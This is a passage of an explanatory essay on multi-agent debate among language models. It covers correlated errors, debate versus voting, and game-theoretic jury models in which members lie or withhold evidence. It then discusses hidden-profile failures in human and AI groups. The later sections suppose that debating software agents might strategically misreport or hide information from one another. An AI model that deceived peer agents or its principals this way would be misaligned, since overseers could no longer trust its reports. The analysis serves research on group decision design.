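Without discussion, a growing group is sure to approach the ceiling if everyone has more than about an 87% chance of having each of the five sources. Above that threshold, each person is more likely than not to have all five (0.87^5 ≈ 0.5), so in a large group most votes are based on the full evidence.

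Discussion gives people a second chance to acquire each source. Suppose they start with a 20% chance of having each one, and absorb 85% of the new sources they hear about. In a large group, someone will almost certainly share each source, so each person ends up with an 88% chance of having it (1 − 0.8 × 0.15). That is just enough to reach the ceiling. Discussion only spreads the sources that members already have, though a larger group may start with more of them.

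The model also identifies four situations in which discussion tends to do harm:

- People's evidence doesn't overlap at the start.
- People share very badly but absorb very well.
- Some evidence is far easier to share than the rest.
- Some evidence is far easier to absorb than the rest.

In all four, some pieces of evidence spread much further than others and so count too often. Suppose one of five agents has evidence worth +2 and each of the others has a separate piece worth −1. The total is −2, and the group correctly votes 4–1 for "no" at first. If only the first agent shares its evidence and everyone absorbs it, each of the others now has a total of +1, and the group votes 5–0 for "yes", even though nobody has copied a vote or reasoned badly. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that a discussion should get people to share a lot and should not favour any kind of evidence, although it may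 favour some speakers.

Their basic model assumes that people weigh evidence correctly and never count the same piece twice. Language models may not meet either condition. For example, an agent that reads the same argument in messages from three other agents could count it three times. Agents answering an exam question also start with the same text, so often they can share only different lines of reasoning.

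In that model, chance determines what people share, but in Ding and Pivato's *Deliberation and epistemic democracy* (2021), people choose. Each person discloses private information to persuade the others of their current view, which may change as they learn from the others. Disclosure is burdensome, so people generally keep some information to themselves. Ding and Pivato find that, under certain conditions, the group still reaches the decision it would have made if everyone had shared everything. Whether discussion helps depends on the voting rule, the size of the group and the presence of neutral members whom the others try to win over.

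### Models that err together before they talk

These arguments ask how much independence discussion destroys. Language models may have little to lose, because companies train them on similar data with similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
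|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and found that the models' departures from human ratings were strongly correlated. On the leaderboards, models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture on HuggingFace, where they had that information. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Picking the best model from each company therefore does not guarantee a diverse panel.

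The chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally tempting, which is rarely true of exam questions, so people would probably exceed them too. Mistakes in the answer key could also make accurate models appear to err together. But later studies suggest that newer models have the problem too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI grader and found that their errors were correlated, even when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher-tier models.

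### How many votes is a panel worth?

A formula from survey statistics turns correlation into an effective number of votes. If n voters' errors have an average pairwise correlation of r, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If n equally variable quantities all have correlation r with one another, their average varies as much as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Nine voters with r = 0.44 therefore count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2.0, independent voters. Doubling the panel to 18 would raise this only to about 2.1, and no panel with that correlation could exceed 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

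*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the models saw another's answers. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

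The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely more than the best single model (71.8%). Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Restricting the panel to the best model from each company lowered the effective number to 1.93. Asking the models to reason before they answered raised the correlation to 0.456. This is a concern for debate because debate relies on written reasoning.

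Some of these shared errors may be differences of interpretation, since the models often marked a contradiction where most annotators did not. But even on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

### What the effective number leaves out

The formula doesn't imply that a panel worth two votes is about as accurate as two independent voters. In another of Kohli's tests, where the same nine models chose the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.44 and the effective number was 1.99. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, 6.8 percentage points below the estimate for independent judges. On the sentence pairs, the gap was 22.0 points, even though the effective number was slightly higher.

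One reason is that the formula says nothing about how accurate the individual voters are. But even panels with equally accurate voters and equal correlations can perform very differently. Here are two panels of three voters answering 100 questions:

| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 24 | 54 | 0 | 22 | 78 |
| Panel B | 42 | 0 | 54 | 4 | 42 |

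If each voter has an equal share of the split votes, every voter in both panels is right on 60 questions, every pair has a correlation of 0.25, and both panels are worth exactly two independent votes. Yet panel A's majority is right almost twice as often as panel B's. It also beats the majority of three equally accurate independent voters, which would be right on 64.8 questions on average. Panel A wastes few correct votes because none of its members are right when its majority is wrong. In panel B, the other two voters often outvote a lone correct voter.

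Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges whose average correlation of 0.21 made them worth about 3.5 independent votes. They found that errors shared by most of the judges affect consensus differently from errors concentrated in a smaller group, and that the two patterns favour different voting methods. They recommend using a small set of questions with trusted answers to measure each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes, then choosing the voting method before applying it to new questions.

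In a debate, this check should use the first-round ballots, because they show how independent the agents were before they read one another's answers. If the agents already shared most of their errors, conformity can reduce their independence less. Discussion is also less useful in that case, because they are less likely to correct mistakes they share.

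## Whether debate improves on an immediate vote

A group that has collected first-round ballots could count them and skip the debate. In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that debate improved reasoning and factual accuracy and did better than majority voting. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes experiments in which debate also did better than having a model correct its own work. But *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) points out that the early studies did not give the methods equal computation. Debating agents write several answers each and read many more, and a group could use the same computation to generate extra independent answers to vote on.

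### Spending the same budget on votes

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with an immediate vote using small models. Three agents that debated for three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics, 5.7 on commonsense questions and 6.6 on exam questions. But debate had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but the debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the debaters reread one another's messages.

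*Think More or Read More?* (2026) counted reading as part of the token budget. Independent voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 equal-budget settings, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap was widest when tokens were scarce and nearly vanished when agents had plenty. However, Qian cites work by Wunderlich and colleagues in which the better method depends on the budget.

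Some of debate's early success may also have come from how researchers extracted agents' answers. *Debate or Vote*, by Choi, Zhu and Li, scored the same small model on school mathematics in two ways. One used Du and colleagues' program, which looks for an answer in free text. In the other, agents were told to end with their answer in a fixed format.

| | Earlier program | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|
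| Single agent | 66.2% | 87.1% |
| Vote among five agents | 67.0% | 94.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 75.3% | 88.7% |

The earlier scoring program marked many correct answers as wrong, and better scoring reversed the result. The errors may have affected debate less because agents copied formats that the program could read.

### Belief as a running count

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why debate adds so little. In their model, agents keep a tally of answers:

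1. Each agent has a count for every possible answer. An agent with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5, or 0.6.
2. All the agents answer at random, with the probabilities that their counts imply.
3. Each agent adds one count for every answer it sees, including its own.
4. The agents answer again using the new counts, and so on.

Take the agent with counts of 3 and 2, and suppose it reads two peers that are each right with probability 0.6. Leaving out its own answer for simplicity, three things can happen:

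| Peers' answers | Probability | New counts (right, wrong) | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.36 | 5, 2 | 0.714 |
| One right | 0.48 | 4, 3 | 0.571 |
| Neither right | 0.16 | 3, 4 | 0.429 |

Weighting the new beliefs by their probabilities gives exactly 0.6. Counts give the same result more quickly, since the agent expects 3 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.2 right counts out of 7, and 4.2/7 = 0.6. The debate will move the agent's belief up or down, but the expected next belief always equals the present one. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

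The theorem holds whenever an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition because they start with the same counts and add the same answers. If the agents differ, a weak agent can expect to gain from reading stronger ones, and a strong agent can expect to lose. When everyone reads everyone and each agent's counts have the same total, the gains and losses cancel, so the group's pooled belief is still a martingale.

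The theorem is about individual agents, and a majority vote can be slightly less accurate after debate than before it. Suppose three agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. An immediate vote is right 64.8% of the time, as in the jury theorem example. If each agent first adds all three answers to its counts, it is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right only 64.2% of the time, because an unlucky first round misleads all three agents together.

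### What happened in the experiments

Choi and colleagues tested five-agent groups on seven benchmarks, with three patterns of communication and two, three or five rounds. These are the average scores, using the best of the nine debate designs for each model:

| | Single agent | Best debate | Immediate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

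The vote was more accurate on average, even though it used only the first five answers and so took less computation than any of the debates. Results varied by task and model. On arithmetic, the vote among Qwen agents was right 99% of the time, compared with 76% for a two-round debate in which every agent read all the others' answers. On commonsense questions, the same debate was more accurate than the vote, at 85.7% to 83.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, voting and debate were nearly equal in accuracy on all four benchmarks tested.

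Choi and colleagues describe the average agent's accuracy as essentially flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. This fits most of the benchmarks, but debate sometimes made Qwen agents less accurate. On formal logic, their average accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. The accuracy curves also appear to start after the first exchange, so they would leave out any change it caused. On arithmetic, Qwen agents working alone were right 81.4% of the time, while the average debater in round 1 was right 54.0% of the time.

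### Answers without reasons

The counting model's most important assumption is that a peer's answer influences other agents but its reasons do not. A complete proof and a lucky guess each add one count. The model therefore rules out the possibility that agents will recognise the better argument, which is what advocates of debate hope for.

Debate can make the average agent more accurate without improving the vote, as in Shu's experiment with code reviewers. For example, if three independent agents are each right 60% of the time and all adopt the majority's first answer, each becomes right 64.8% of the time. The group's verdict stays the same because the majority already held that answer.

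Choi and colleagues tested how much recognising right answers could help by locking in an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in an ordinary debate. This rule needs the answer key, so it can't be used in practice. Two practical versions used the previous round's majority answer in place of the correct one. They raised the average accuracy of Qwen's debates to about 76%, slightly below that of the immediate vote.

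### An argument that debate should win

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion from a different model. They assume that each response reflects some underlying interpretation of the task, and that agents use one another's responses to work out which interpretation is correct. By Bayes' rule, an agent's belief in an interpretation is proportional to

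(belief before reading the responses) × (probability of each response under that interpretation, all multiplied together)

They assume that at least one first-round response fits the true interpretation better than any other, and that responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. They prove from these and some milder assumptions that debate is more accurate than the first majority vote.

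The proof has two gaps. One is that it shows only that a group with one such response does better than a group with none, which doesn't imply its conclusion that accuracy must rise every round. Suppose an agent finds two interpretations equally plausible, then reads one response that is twice as likely under the true interpretation and two that are each twice as likely under the false one. The odds on the true interpretation become 2 × ½ × ½ = ½, so the agent's belief in it falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

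The proof also assumes that the first vote is about as accurate as the average agent, which ignores the accuracy gained by voting. If seven independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 71% of the time, and the gap widens as the group grows. Debate could therefore make every agent more accurate and still produce a less accurate answer than the first vote.

The experiments are more favourable to debate than those of Choi and colleagues. Seven agents debated for up to ten rounds, mostly on tasks where they had to judge other models' responses. Debate beat a vote among seven answers in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost 6 and tied 1, though most of the differences were smaller than the margins of error. Debate raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 77.8% to 81.8% at judging which response followed an instruction better, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 81.8% to 74.0% at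 judging the plausibility of statements about sport. The debates used much more computation than the votes, so these gains don't show that debate is the better use of a fixed amount of computation.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two theories are compatible. They say debate neither helps nor hurts when agents are alike and exchange everything, and corrects errors when an agent has a good answer that others can build on. But a right answer can be present in both cases. In the counting example, at least one peer is right 84% of the time, and expected belief still doesn't rise. The theories differ on whether agents give right answers more weight than wrong ones.

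### Giving right answers more weight

One way to do this is to weight answers by confidence. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, had agents score their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10, and proved that expected belief in the truth rises if more confident answers are more likely to be right. For the agent with counts of 3 and 2, expected belief rises from 0.6 to about 0.66 if right answers come with enough confidence to count as 1.5 and wrong ones count as 0.5. It falls to 0.54 if the weights are reversed because the agents are most confident when they are wrong.

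Language models are often overconfident, so asking them for a confidence score may not help. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, agents stated their confidence and saw one another's answers in order of confidence, but debating still did worse than revising alone. Zhu and colleagues instead trained models to report confidence that matched their accuracy and to use other agents' scores when they revised.

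They also tried starting with more varied answers. A program collected ten answers and picked five that were as different as possible, which raised the chance that at least one was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. These are the results on a broad exam (MMLU) and on hard science questions (GPQA):

| | Immediate vote | Ordinary debate | Varied start | Trained confidence | Both changes |
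|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, exam | 76.4% | 72.7% | 74.3% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Llama, exam | 71.1% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 72.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen, science | 33.5% | 33.9% | 33.4% | 35.0% | 36.1% |
| Llama, science | 29.0% | 31.6% | 32.1% | 35.2% | 35.2% |

A varied start alone did worse than voting on the exam, perhaps because it can turn a correct majority into a minority. If seven of ten answers are right and the other three are all different, the program must choose all three wrong ones, so at most two of the five starting answers are right. This example casts doubt on an assumption in Zhu and colleagues' proof that variety helps, namely that debate never becomes less successful as the number of distinct answers rises. Across their ordinary debates, the correlation between initial variety and improvement was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

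The two changes together beat the vote on all eight benchmark scores for both models. However, the voters seem to have been the original, untrained models, and they used far less computation. Training may have improved the agents' own answers as well as their debating, so a vote among the trained agents would have been a better comparison.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add reasons to the counting model. Each agent tallies its peers' answers, then judges their reasoning and adds counts of its own, a step called private critique. Suppose this step adds one count, of which 0.8 goes to the right answer on average. The agent that started with 3 right counts and 2 wrong ones would then have an expected 3 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 5 right counts out of 8, so its expected belief in the right answer would rise from 0.6 to 0.625. If only 0.6 of the added count went to the right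 answer, matching the agent's existing belief, its expected belief would stay at 0.6.

Each new count matters less as the total grows, so an equally useful critique in the next round adds only 0.018. Agents that read the same transcript also make more similar errors, and voting corrects fewer of those errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that these two effects explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then stall or get worse.

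Liu and colleagues' training method aims to make critique more accurate. A model solves a mathematics problem several times, reads two of its own attempts, which often disagree, and earns a reward if its next answer is right. In one version, the program picks the model's two most common answers and shuffles their order, so that the model can't learn to prefer whichever comes first. The researchers found that this improved both debate and solo problem-solving.

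### Debating only some questions

If debate helps on some questions and hurts on others, a group could use it only where it is likely to help. Yoa and colleagues have a leader agent answer first. A program checks the probabilities that the leader's model gave to the tokens in its answer. If the model was confident, the answer stands. Otherwise the leader consults other agents one at a time, starting with a critic, until it is confident enough.

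The probabilities were a useful signal on a set of 500 mathematics problems. When the least likely token in the answer had a probability of at least 0.99, the answer was right 85.5% of the time. When it was below 0.5, the answer was right 50.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the methods compared as follows:

| | Accuracy | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 80.0% | 700 |
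| Debate among three agents | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Vote among seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Leader with selective consultation | 87.2% | 1,100 |
| Vote among five such leaders | 88.0% | 5,400 |

The leader beats the seven-answer vote by only four problems, so the saving in tokens is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. Yoa and colleagues also prove that selective debate beats the leader alone, but they assume that a right answer from a peer helps the leader and that consulting peers does no harm when none of them is right. They didn't test a leader that reconsidered its uncertain answers alone. In earlier experiments, models changed many answers simply because they were asked to reconsider, so the peers may contribute less to the gain than the results suggest.

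A split vote may be a poorer trigger for debate. *Statistical Scouting* used three initial answers to predict when debate would help. This method identified questions on which debate was safe, but not those on which it was useful. Overall, debate did only slightly better than voting, because its gains and losses largely cancelled out.

### What extra votes cannot fix

Voting works well when the right answer is the most common one, even if most agents miss it. If a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes over many wrong answers, the right answer will usually win a large vote. But if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, adding votes makes that wrong answer more likely to win. Debate can do better in this second case if agents who read both solutions can tell which one is sound. That is most plausible for problems whose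 solutions are easier to check than to find.

Debate may work better among different models because they make different mistakes. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents. Most of these reversals happened in the first exchange. A fair comparison with an immediate vote would also count the correct majorities that debate overturns and measure what extra votes could achieve with the same compute.

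Copies of one model working from the same text have less to learn from each other. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three such agents debate whether documents supported claims. The panel did reliably better than a single agent on two sets of claims, reliably worse on one and about the same on three. The single agent ran on a different variant of the model, so debate may not explain the differences. But the second round of arguments contained little new, and much of the change came from the panel becoming more inclined to give one verdict over another.

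On opinion questions, a vote after debate may give almost the same result as an immediate vote, since the agents that Qian studied rarely changed their choices.

Almost all these comparisons used small or older models, and stronger models may be better at recognising a good argument. Even so, when all the agents have the same information, the group can often skip debate and collect a larger number of independent answers instead. This doesn't work when one agent has evidence the others lack, because counting uninformed answers won't recover that evidence.

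## Why agents may withhold information before a vote

Debate can bring out evidence that only one agent has, but only if that agent reports it and the others use it. When members of a group want different decisions, one who expects to be outvoted can gain by lying, a problem that economists and political scientists have studied. Psychologists have studied groups whose members all want the same thing but still overlook what only one of them knows.

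### A jury that cannot talk

Most of the strategic models describe a jury. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror receives a private signal, "guilty" or "innocent", which is correct with probability p. Each juror also has a threshold of doubt and wants to convict if the probability of guilt is above it.

In 1998, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer asked how such jurors would vote if a conviction had to be unanimous and they couldn't talk first. A juror's vote then matters only when everyone else votes to convict. If the other eleven members of a twelve-person jury vote according to their signals, a juror with an innocent signal can reason that, when their vote matters, there are eleven guilty signals against one, so it is better to convict. But if everyone reasons this way, a vote to convict no longer reveals much about the voter's signal.

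The jurors reach an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, when those with innocent signals vote to convict only some of the time. Call that probability s. If all n jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not, s solves

[(p + (1 − p)s) / (1 − p + ps)]^(n−1) = p / (1 − p)

The left side is how strongly the other jurors' votes point to guilt, and the right side is how strongly one innocent signal points the other way. With twelve jurors and p = 0.7, s is about 0.82, which gives these error rates:

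| | Convicts an innocent defendant | Acquits a guilty defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, if everyone followed their signals | almost never | 98.6% |
| Unanimity, in equilibrium | 20.7% | 47.8% |
| Seven votes needed to convict | 3.9% | 11.8% |

So a rule meant to protect innocent defendants convicts about five times as many of them as a bare majority does. This happens even though the jurors' aims don't conflict, because each has to guess what the others know from how they would vote.

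### A straw poll before the vote

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) replied that real juries talk before they vote. In the model, jurors take a non-binding straw poll, see the totals, and then cast their binding votes. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because sending a message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and nobody can check whether the message is true.

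If the jurors' thresholds are close enough, they report their signals honestly and then vote on the combined evidence. Coughlan found that unanimity then does better than any other rule at avoiding mistaken verdicts. A three-person jury with p = 0.8 shows what "close enough" means. After an honest poll, the probability of guilt can take only four values:

| Guilty signals | Probability of guilt |
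|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 98.5% |

A difference between jurors' thresholds matters only if some possible evidence would lead them to different verdicts. Jurors with thresholds of 85% and 95% always agree, since both convict only on three guilty signals. Jurors with thresholds of 75% and 85% are just as far apart, but they disagree whenever there are two guilty signals.

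### When a juror gains by lying

Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, describe a jury of three whose members disagree more sharply. Two cautious jurors convict only on three guilty signals, while the third, who is harsh, convicts on even one. In the example with p = 0.8, thresholds of 90% for the cautious jurors and 10% for the harsh one would produce this pattern.

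Suppose everyone knows who is harsh, both cautious jurors have guilty signals, and the harsh juror has an innocent one.

- If the harsh juror is honest, guilt is 80% likely and the cautious jurors acquit.
- If the harsh juror claims to have a guilty signal, the cautious jurors think guilt is 98.5% likely and convict, which is what the harsh juror wants on the true evidence.

The harsh juror risks nothing by lying, because if either cautious juror has an innocent signal, both will acquit whatever the harsh juror reports. This is true under both majority rule and unanimity.

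The cautious jurors can work this out too, so they ignore the harsh juror's report. Their own two guilty signals make guilt 94% likely, which is enough for them to convict. Although no one is deceived, the jury loses a third of its evidence and convicts 4% of innocent defendants, compared with 0.8% if all three signals were known.

The harsh juror lies because the others hold the majority. Meirowitz (2005), in *Deliberative democracy or market democracy*, finds that across a wide range of institutions, members who expect to be in the minority have a reason to misreport what they know. The problem may be worse in large groups. Odora, in *Deliberation and Voting*, considers voters who agree on the best candidate in some situations and disagree in others, and shows that with enough such voters, honest communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule. But whether members share what they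 know also depends on how evidence is spread among them. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, changed the model's signals to reflect how consistent the information is, and found that members with different preferences could then share all of it.

### Not knowing what the others want

Jurors often don't know one another's thresholds. Austen-Smith and Feddersen show that this uncertainty can make honesty possible under majority rule. Suppose each of the other two jurors is equally likely to be cautious or harsh. A harsh juror with an innocent signal, still with p = 0.8, can change the verdict by lying in only two situations:

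| The other two jurors | Chance | Verdict after an honest report | Verdict after a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious, both with guilty signals | 4% | acquittal, unwanted | conviction, wanted |
| Both harsh, both with innocent signals | 13% | acquittal, wanted | conviction, unwanted |

The lie backfires more often than it helps, because a juror with an innocent signal should expect the others to have innocent signals too. In general, if q is the chance that another juror is cautious, a harsh juror does best to be honest when

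((1 − q) / q)² ≥ p(1 − p) / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

With p = 0.8, this holds for q up to about 64%. By symmetry, a cautious juror tempted to hide a guilty signal is honest when q is at least 36%. Between those values, all three jurors can be honest.

Under unanimity, a harsh juror gains by lying and risks nothing. The case in the second row of the table is no longer a deterrent, because a harsh juror who lies when all three signals are innocent can still vote to acquit, and that one vote prevents the conviction. The lie also helps more often, since it now works whenever both other jurors have guilty signals and at least one of them is cautious, which has a probability of 12%.

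Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove a general result about when members will be fully honest before a vote. They assume that every combination of aims and signals is possible, that some evidence would convince every member, and that all members agree which way each signal points. Under a unanimity rule, full honesty is an equilibrium only if the members would never disagree once they had all the evidence, and they all know this. Any group that can be fully honest under unanimity can also be fully honest under any other threshold for conviction. The theorem covers only full honesty, and they leave open which rule is best when members share part of what they know.

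The favorable result for majority rule is less secure, because the example assumes that a harsh juror minds a conviction on no guilty signals as much as an acquittal on two. A juror with a 10% threshold normally would not, since the expected loss from a wrong verdict is proportional to the gap between the probability of guilt and the threshold. That gap is 8.5 points in the first case and 70 in the second. Lying then gains 0.04 × 0.70 = 0.028 and loses only 0.13 × 0.085 = 0.011, so the harsh juror lies under majority rule too.

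If jurors weigh mistakes in this way, then at any signal accuracy, a harsh or cautious juror is honest only when the others are more likely to be of the same type. This can't be true for both types at once, so this jury can't be fully honest even under majority rule. The theorem about unanimity still holds, because it doesn't depend on how jurors weigh the two mistakes.

### Claims that others can check

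All of this assumes that nobody can verify a juror's report. Suppose instead that jurors can either prove what their signals were or stay silent. Under unanimity, only harsh jurors want to mislead the others, since a cautious juror can always block a conviction. If everyone assumes that a silent juror has an innocent signal, a harsh juror gains nothing by hiding one.

Under majority rule, a cautious juror facing two harsh colleagues also has a reason to hide evidence of guilt. That juror gains by staying silent if the others take silence as a sign of innocence, but if they take it as a sign of guilt, a harsh juror gains by hiding evidence of innocence. So when evidence can be checked, unanimity becomes the better rule for getting jurors to share it.

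Software agents can often supply evidence that other agents can check, such as a quoted document or the output of a program. If an agent reports only an impression, the others cannot verify it. A group of agents with different aims should therefore probably ask for checkable evidence before it considers the voting rule.

### Rules that talk makes equivalent

In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) let voters communicate in any form, public or private, over any number of rounds. They prove that the set of possible equilibrium outcomes is then the same for every voting threshold between unanimity for one option and unanimity for the other.

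In one example, four jurors receive signals that are right 75% of the time. Jurors 1 and 2 have a threshold of 40%, and jurors 3 and 4 have a threshold of 60%, so they disagree when exactly two signals point to guilt. One policy is to convict whenever at least two of the first three jurors have guilty signals. If two votes are enough to convict, the jury can carry out this policy without talking if the first three jurors follow their signals and juror 4 always votes to acquit.

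If conviction takes three votes, juror 4 would always have to vote to convict. But when juror 4 has an innocent signal and the deciding vote, two of the four signals point to guilt. Guilt is then only 50% likely, so juror 4 would rather acquit and wouldn't follow the arrangement.

Discussion before the vote removes the difference between voting rules that don't require unanimity. The jurors can settle on a verdict during the discussion and then all vote for it. If all four vote the same way, no single juror can change the verdict, whether conviction takes two votes or three, so nobody has a reason to vote differently. What the jurors are willing to reveal therefore depends on how the discussion turns their reports into a verdict, not on the voting rule. If the verdict must be unanimous, however, one juror can undo the agreement, so unanimity allows fewer outcomes. The equivalence between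 rules extends to choices among many options and to most familiar voting rules, as long as no single voter has a veto.

The theorem compares the possible outcomes under each rule, and two groups with the same possible outcomes may behave quite differently. It also doesn't guarantee that people will be honest. Still, it is consistent with a pattern in debates among language models. Shu's seven code reviewers were nearly always unanimous after one round, so requiring five or six votes instead of four would have made little difference by then.

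### What people do in the laboratory

People seem to be more honest than these models predict when their interests conflict, and less honest when their interests don't conflict. Gerardi and Yariv describe an experiment by Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, published in 2000, that reproduced Coughlan's straw poll. Participants tended to reveal their signals, but not as fully as the theory predicted.

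In 2011, Yariv and Jacob Goeree published a larger test. They varied whether group members had common or conflicting interests, whether a decision took a simple majority, two-thirds or unanimity, and whether members could talk freely before voting. When members could not talk, the voting rules led to clearly different decisions, much as the theory predicts. Talking reduced these differences and improved decisions under every rule. Participants mostly sent their messages to the whole group and consistently revealed their private information, and their messages were a good guide to the group's choice.

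These results are encouraging, but they may depend on people's dislike of lying, even to strangers in an experiment. It would be risky to assume that software agents share this dislike, because their honesty depends on their training and instructions. The laboratory groups could also communicate for free. When later experiments charged participants for communicating, the differences between voting rules returned, and communication stayed high only when the group had to reach a unanimous consensus. Every message between debating agents uses computation, and a designer who limits the length of a debate to save computation may bring those differences back.

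*Information Sharing in Small Group Deliberation* (Myers, 2009) combined the strategic and psychological explanations in one experimental design. Its initial results suggested that people rarely share information perfectly.

### What the models mean for deliberative ideals

Landa and Meirowitz (2009), in *Game Theory, Information, and Deliberative Democracy*, argue that game theory is well suited to studying deliberative institutions, provided it works with a broad notion of rationality and a diverse set of motives. A game in which jurors lie whenever lying benefits them may seem to miss the point of deliberative democracy, whose theorists often ask people to give reasons that appeal to the common good. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, reports that Feddersen was looking into how ethically minded voters would change the models.

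On this view, the models are most useful for finding out which arrangements discourage honesty. They can also support a norm against arguments that reveal self-interest. Austen-Smith and Feddersen note that jurors with different aims do not fully share their evidence when they know one another's biases. They conclude that such a norm could help people share evidence, while a rule requiring everyone to declare their biases first would discourage sharing. But their majority-rule example depends on how jurors weigh mistakes, so it seems a weak basis for hiding anyone's interests, especially when members can check one another's evidence.

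### Hidden profiles

Groups can also fail to share information even when nobody has a reason to conceal it. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four to choose a student body president from several invented candidates. They gave some groups a hidden profile, in which the facts favouring the best candidate are spread among the members so that each member's own facts favour someone else. These groups could have found the best candidate by pooling their facts, but they tended to choose whoever had the most support at the start.

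Here is a small example with three members and two options. Each fact counts as one point in favour of an option.

| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | one, known only to member 1 | the same two | B |
| Member 2 | one, known only to member 2 | the same two | B |
| Member 3 | one, known only to member 3 | the same two | B |
| All facts together | three | two | A |

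An immediate vote goes 3–0 to B. Discussion could correct this but is unlikely to, even if members choose at random which facts to mention. If each member mentions each fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), while a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. All three facts in favour of A come up in only 2.7% of discussions (0.3³). Because all three members start out favouring B, they may also see no need to keep talking.

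Later research supports the general pattern. *Consilience* (2026), which addresses hidden profiles among AI agents, cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod. The meta-analysis found that groups spent much more of their discussion on information everyone had than on information only one member had. Groups were also significantly less likely to find the right answer with a hidden profile than when every member had all the facts.

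### Language models with hidden profiles

Li, Naito and Shirado built the benchmark HiddenBench to test whether groups of language models have the same weakness. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes the benchmark, which contains 65 tasks on subjects such as healthcare and organisational planning. Five tasks come from experiments that had produced strong hidden-profile effects in people, and they keep the original options and division of facts. Each agent receives the shared facts and a private clue, and the agents discuss the problem before they decide.

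The researchers built the benchmark after groups of models had consistently failed a first set of such tasks. They designed it to isolate failures of coordination, so the hard part is meant to be bringing the facts together, not reasoning about them afterwards. *Consilience* reports that groups of language models fail in many of the same ways people do, and cautions that adding agents or rounds of discussion doesn't guarantee better decisions.

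Some newer models do much better. In Anthropic's tests, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents usually chose correctly, though less often than a single agent with all the facts.

When a group answers incorrectly, researchers can find out whether an agent never shared a private fact or the others ignored it. They can check the transcript for each private fact, then give a new agent only the facts that were mentioned. If the new agent answers correctly, the group had enough evidence but failed to use it.

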